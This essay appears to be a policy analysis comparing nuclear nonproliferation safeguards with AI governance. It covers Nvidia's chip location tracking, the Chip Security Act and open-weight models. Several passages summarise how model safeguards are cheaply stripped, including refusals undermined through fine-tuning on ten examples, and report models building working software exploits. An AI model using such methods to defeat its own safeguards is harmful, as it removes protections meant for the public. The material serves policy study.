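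Nvidia has had a tool called Fleet Intelligence since 2025. It estimates the location of GPUs from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It began as optional software for data centre operators to monitor power use, workload and overheating, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. It now covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data centre chips.

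On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are still there. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed self-reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families.

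Fleet Intelligence is also the closest thing to large-scale usage reporting that exists. It shows an operator how hard the chips are working, but it doesn't show a government what they are being used to train. Tamper-evident hardware, such as a casing that shows whether anyone has opened it, would serve the same purpose for chips as an inspector's seal on a hatch. For AI chips it is still mostly a proposal, though Nvidia's tool can check a chip's integrity cryptographically.

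### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

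The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser. It gives the department a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip, so the law might not change the chips themselves.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out another weakness in the act. It calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for by moving smuggled chips back into place or incriminating ones out. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at short notice, a practice the department could still write into its rules.

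In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment that would begin with an official assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them (House Rules Committee, 2026). By July, Senate leaders were expected to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

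None of the three bills is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote rental. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. In May the Senate separately passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026)).

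In November the Commerce Department, acting on its own authority, began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from using chips there remotely. Nvidia says it will apply the new remote-access rules worldwide.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia is about to impose a version of tracking on its customers, which makes it hard to call the basic idea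 infeasible.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks would give hackers a new way into the systems that the chips run in the United States and allied countries. Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia about "potential backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia's tool eases this concern because customers install it themselves, can read its source code, and face no remote "kill switch". But a legally required mechanism in every chip would be harder to inspect or remove, and a flaw in it could affect every buyer at once.

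The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds to privacy concerns by saying that location signals do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a location signal alone, which does not have to reveal much more than which chip responded and how quickly. But Fleet Intelligence collects much more, and a record of a data centre's workload could be valuable to its competitors. Nvidia has not said whether US officials will see the data outside audits.

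Some industry groups worry that foreign buyers will avoid chips that report to Americans. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that companies backing the bill disagree. They and the Action Fund argue that verification would increase sales, because officials could approve exports to countries like Malaysia without fearing that the chips would end up in China. Without verification, the Action Fund says, the government has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and looser ones that smugglers exploit.

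Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, takes a similar view. He told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, but that his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. The argument for more sales therefore depends on the Commerce Department granting licences faster to buyers who accept tracking. The committee's text leaves the choice of mechanism, and much of the timing, to the department.

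## Where the nuclear experience applies to AI and where it does not

The nuclear record is a good guide to whom an AI safeguard will stop, but a much poorer one to what anyone can do once a model's weights are public. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, most of them about arms races, treaties, agencies and regulators. Barriers built into the technology raise more practical questions, such as whether anyone can recover the dangerous material or capability and who can insist on a safer version.

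### Material and copies

Inspectors can measure stocks of highly enriched uranium and countries can return them, so the American conversion programme could still undo much of the damage from exports that had begun 20 years earlier.

A developer has to finish its protective work before releasing a model, whereas a reactor operator can change fuel after 30 years. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copies can be hard to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. Workers can find a radio on a mast and take it down, although replacing equipment on a large scale can be expensive. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace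 telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

Nuclear technology also includes information, whose history looks more like AI's. Once A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs, nobody could take them back. However, someone with a model's weights needs only a suitable computer, whereas a government with a centrifuge design still had to build a plant and find uranium, which took years and gave intelligence agencies something to look for.

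Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the two at length. According to Hatz, it concedes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The second difference is more serious because training a leading model takes a great many chips, but altering a finished one takes few. Controls on chips therefore affect who can build new models but do little about copies of existing ones.

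Rules based on computing power have the same gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that stripping a model's safeguards takes too little computing to reach the threshold for regulating modified models.

### Which adversary a barrier stops

The finding that extra work hinders a thief far more than a plant's owner applies to AI almost unchanged, and a person who downloads a model is in the owner's position. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.AI's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. An earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.2, had almost no safeguards to strip. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use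 biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

A barrier that stops only amateurs is more useful in AI than in nuclear proliferation, because only states have built nuclear weapons, while small groups and individuals can do serious harm by hacking. The House committees cite an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with an open-source Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

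A barrier to misusing an AI model can fail for everyone at once, because one skilled person can remove it and publish the modified model. In the nuclear case, a gang that purifies stolen plutonium does not make the task easier for the next gang.

Keeping the weights private does not remove the problem entirely. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to undermine a hosted model's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The developer of a hosted model can at least reject the fine-tuning job or delete the altered version.

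### How barriers age

The radiation from spent fuel halves about every 30 years, so planners can work out decades in advance when it will stop protecting the plutonium. If an AI barrier consists of computing cost, it weakens as computing gets cheaper. Gomes quotes Stanford's AI Index for a fall in hardware costs of about 30 percent a year. If nothing else changed, the cost of removing a safeguard after t years would be:

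cost = original cost × 0.7^t

| Years | Radiation barrier left | Computing barrier left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 17% |
| 10 | 79% | 3% |

Better methods make the decline steeper. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. This is the price of using a model, not of removing its safeguards, so it only roughly indicates how quickly a safeguard might weaken. Unlike caesium, whose radioactivity declines predictably, a safeguard can also fail without warning when someone finds a better attack, as TAR did under independent testing.

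The danger a safeguard guards against can also fade with time, which may favor AI. Plutonium stays usable for tens of thousands of years, but a model's hacking ability loses value as software owners fix their flaws. Until a repair reaches users, a model may still be able to exploit the flaw. The research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each attack should stop working once users install the repair. Instructions for making a pathogen do not expire in this way, so it is more important for safeguards to last in biology than in hacking.

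### Who can demand adoption

The United States could press foreign reactor operators to convert from highly enriched uranium because it supplied much of that fuel and could refuse to send more. No government has comparable leverage over the developers of open-weight models. The leading developers of these models are Chinese and give them away. A user who dislikes an American company's restrictions can switch to an open-weight model that is only a little worse.

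Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much worse in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on a general index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other groups have made similar estimates, some of them for hacking ability alone:

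| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General | The best available at each date | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
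| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates are based on different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability has no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 was already only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024. All these figures understate how far open-weight models are behind the leading laboratories' unreleased models.

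American companies now use Chinese developers' models, the reverse of the position that gave Washington its leverage over reactor fuel. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Both companies told the House committees that they had paid the developers nothing.

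*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen of the two committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the lawmakers' inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. A ban might protect the government's own systems, but it would put little pressure on developers who were not charging for the weights. Any leverage may even be on the Chinese side, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

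Washington does have leverage over chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Gomes proposes that Washington use this leverage to spread safeguards, by giving wider export markets to manufacturers that build tamper-resistant controls into their chips. But DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American export restrictions, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders since.

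A developer can also adopt a safeguard voluntarily. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this account unusually frank for a product launch but noted that outsiders could not check the company's test results until the weights came out.

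### When others decline to follow

France, Britain and Japan kept reprocessing after the United States stopped under Carter, but American restraint still had a benefit at home. The United States did not accumulate a large stock of civilian plutonium that it would have had to guard, and the French stock stayed in France. Restraint in AI has less of this local benefit. If one company withholds a dangerous model and another publishes an equally capable one, people in the first company's country can download the published model.

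In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer believed anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

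Withholding the model therefore gained about five months, and people disagree about how much those months mattered. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" was the right word for an expensive, turbulent period of repairs.

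Lambert's evidence has a gap because defenders had those five months to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. A quiet September therefore does not show what would have happened in April.

### The nuclear model and its critics

Supporters of the nuclear analogy mostly apply it to institutions. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Baker, also covered in the review, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on the arms race to warn that unrestrained competition would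 speed up the spread of unsafe technology.

Gomes wants an international body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear material, and suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could copy them secretly. Hardware would have to check in periodically or lose some of its functions. Existing chips would remain outside the system for years, and the second rule is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights at all, so the plan would work better for smaller open models than for the leading ones.

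The opposing case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rests on three differences:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is a weapon.
- AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers move chips, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
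- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The article describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. It favors modeling AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the comparison with nuclear risk but agrees that AI spreads much faster and has far lower barriers to entry.

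The point about inputs is the strongest, and it is decisive for published weights. It is less decisive for chips, because the nuclear cartel's control was also imperfect, and American control over enriched uranium was useful for decades before other suppliers weakened it. The third difference has little bearing on design measures, because they affect enrichment levels, delays and the chance of detection, all of which are matters of degree.

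Critics also say that Hiroshima gave governments a shared fear of nuclear weapons, and that they have no such fear of AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that this is too simple, because the shock of 1945 did not by itself persuade leaders to stop proliferation. The refusals of 1977 fit this argument, since governments that feared nuclear war still wanted plutonium.

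Hatz makes a more modest case for the analogy, arguing that it provides concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals conceivable, and helps people see what is likely to fail. For that last use, the differences between the two fields are also informative.

### The benefits of open release

Most of the countries that separated plutonium never recovered the money they spent on it. Open-weight models are already useful to many people, so a rule against publishing them would deprive people of far more than Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing did.

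Some of the benefit is scientific. For instance, researchers needed the weights to run the experiments that exposed TAR's weaknesses. Defenders can also run a capable model to look for flaws in private code before attackers do, without sending the code to another company. Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence.

Many countries also have no practical way to train a leading model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the specialised chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere can still download a small model, adapt it to its own language and keep its citizens' data at home. Gomes mainly argues that restrictions without an alternative would push such users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools, where regulators would see less. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. It includes a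 survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but employees' behaviour is a poor guide to what governments or criminals would do.

Even the House chairmen, who regard Chinese models as a security risk, recommend building American open-weight models to compete with them. They object to who makes the models and what might be hidden in them, and only partly to their open release.

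A published model is therefore more like a research reactor, which provides useful neutrons whether it runs on HEU or LEU, than like separated plutonium. Data filtering similarly tries to remove hazardous biology knowledge while keeping the model useful. Removing hacking ability sacrifices more usefulness, because a model that cannot write a working attack is also less help to an engineer who needs to prove that a flaw is real. Moonshot's precaution therefore probably made its model less useful to some honest users.
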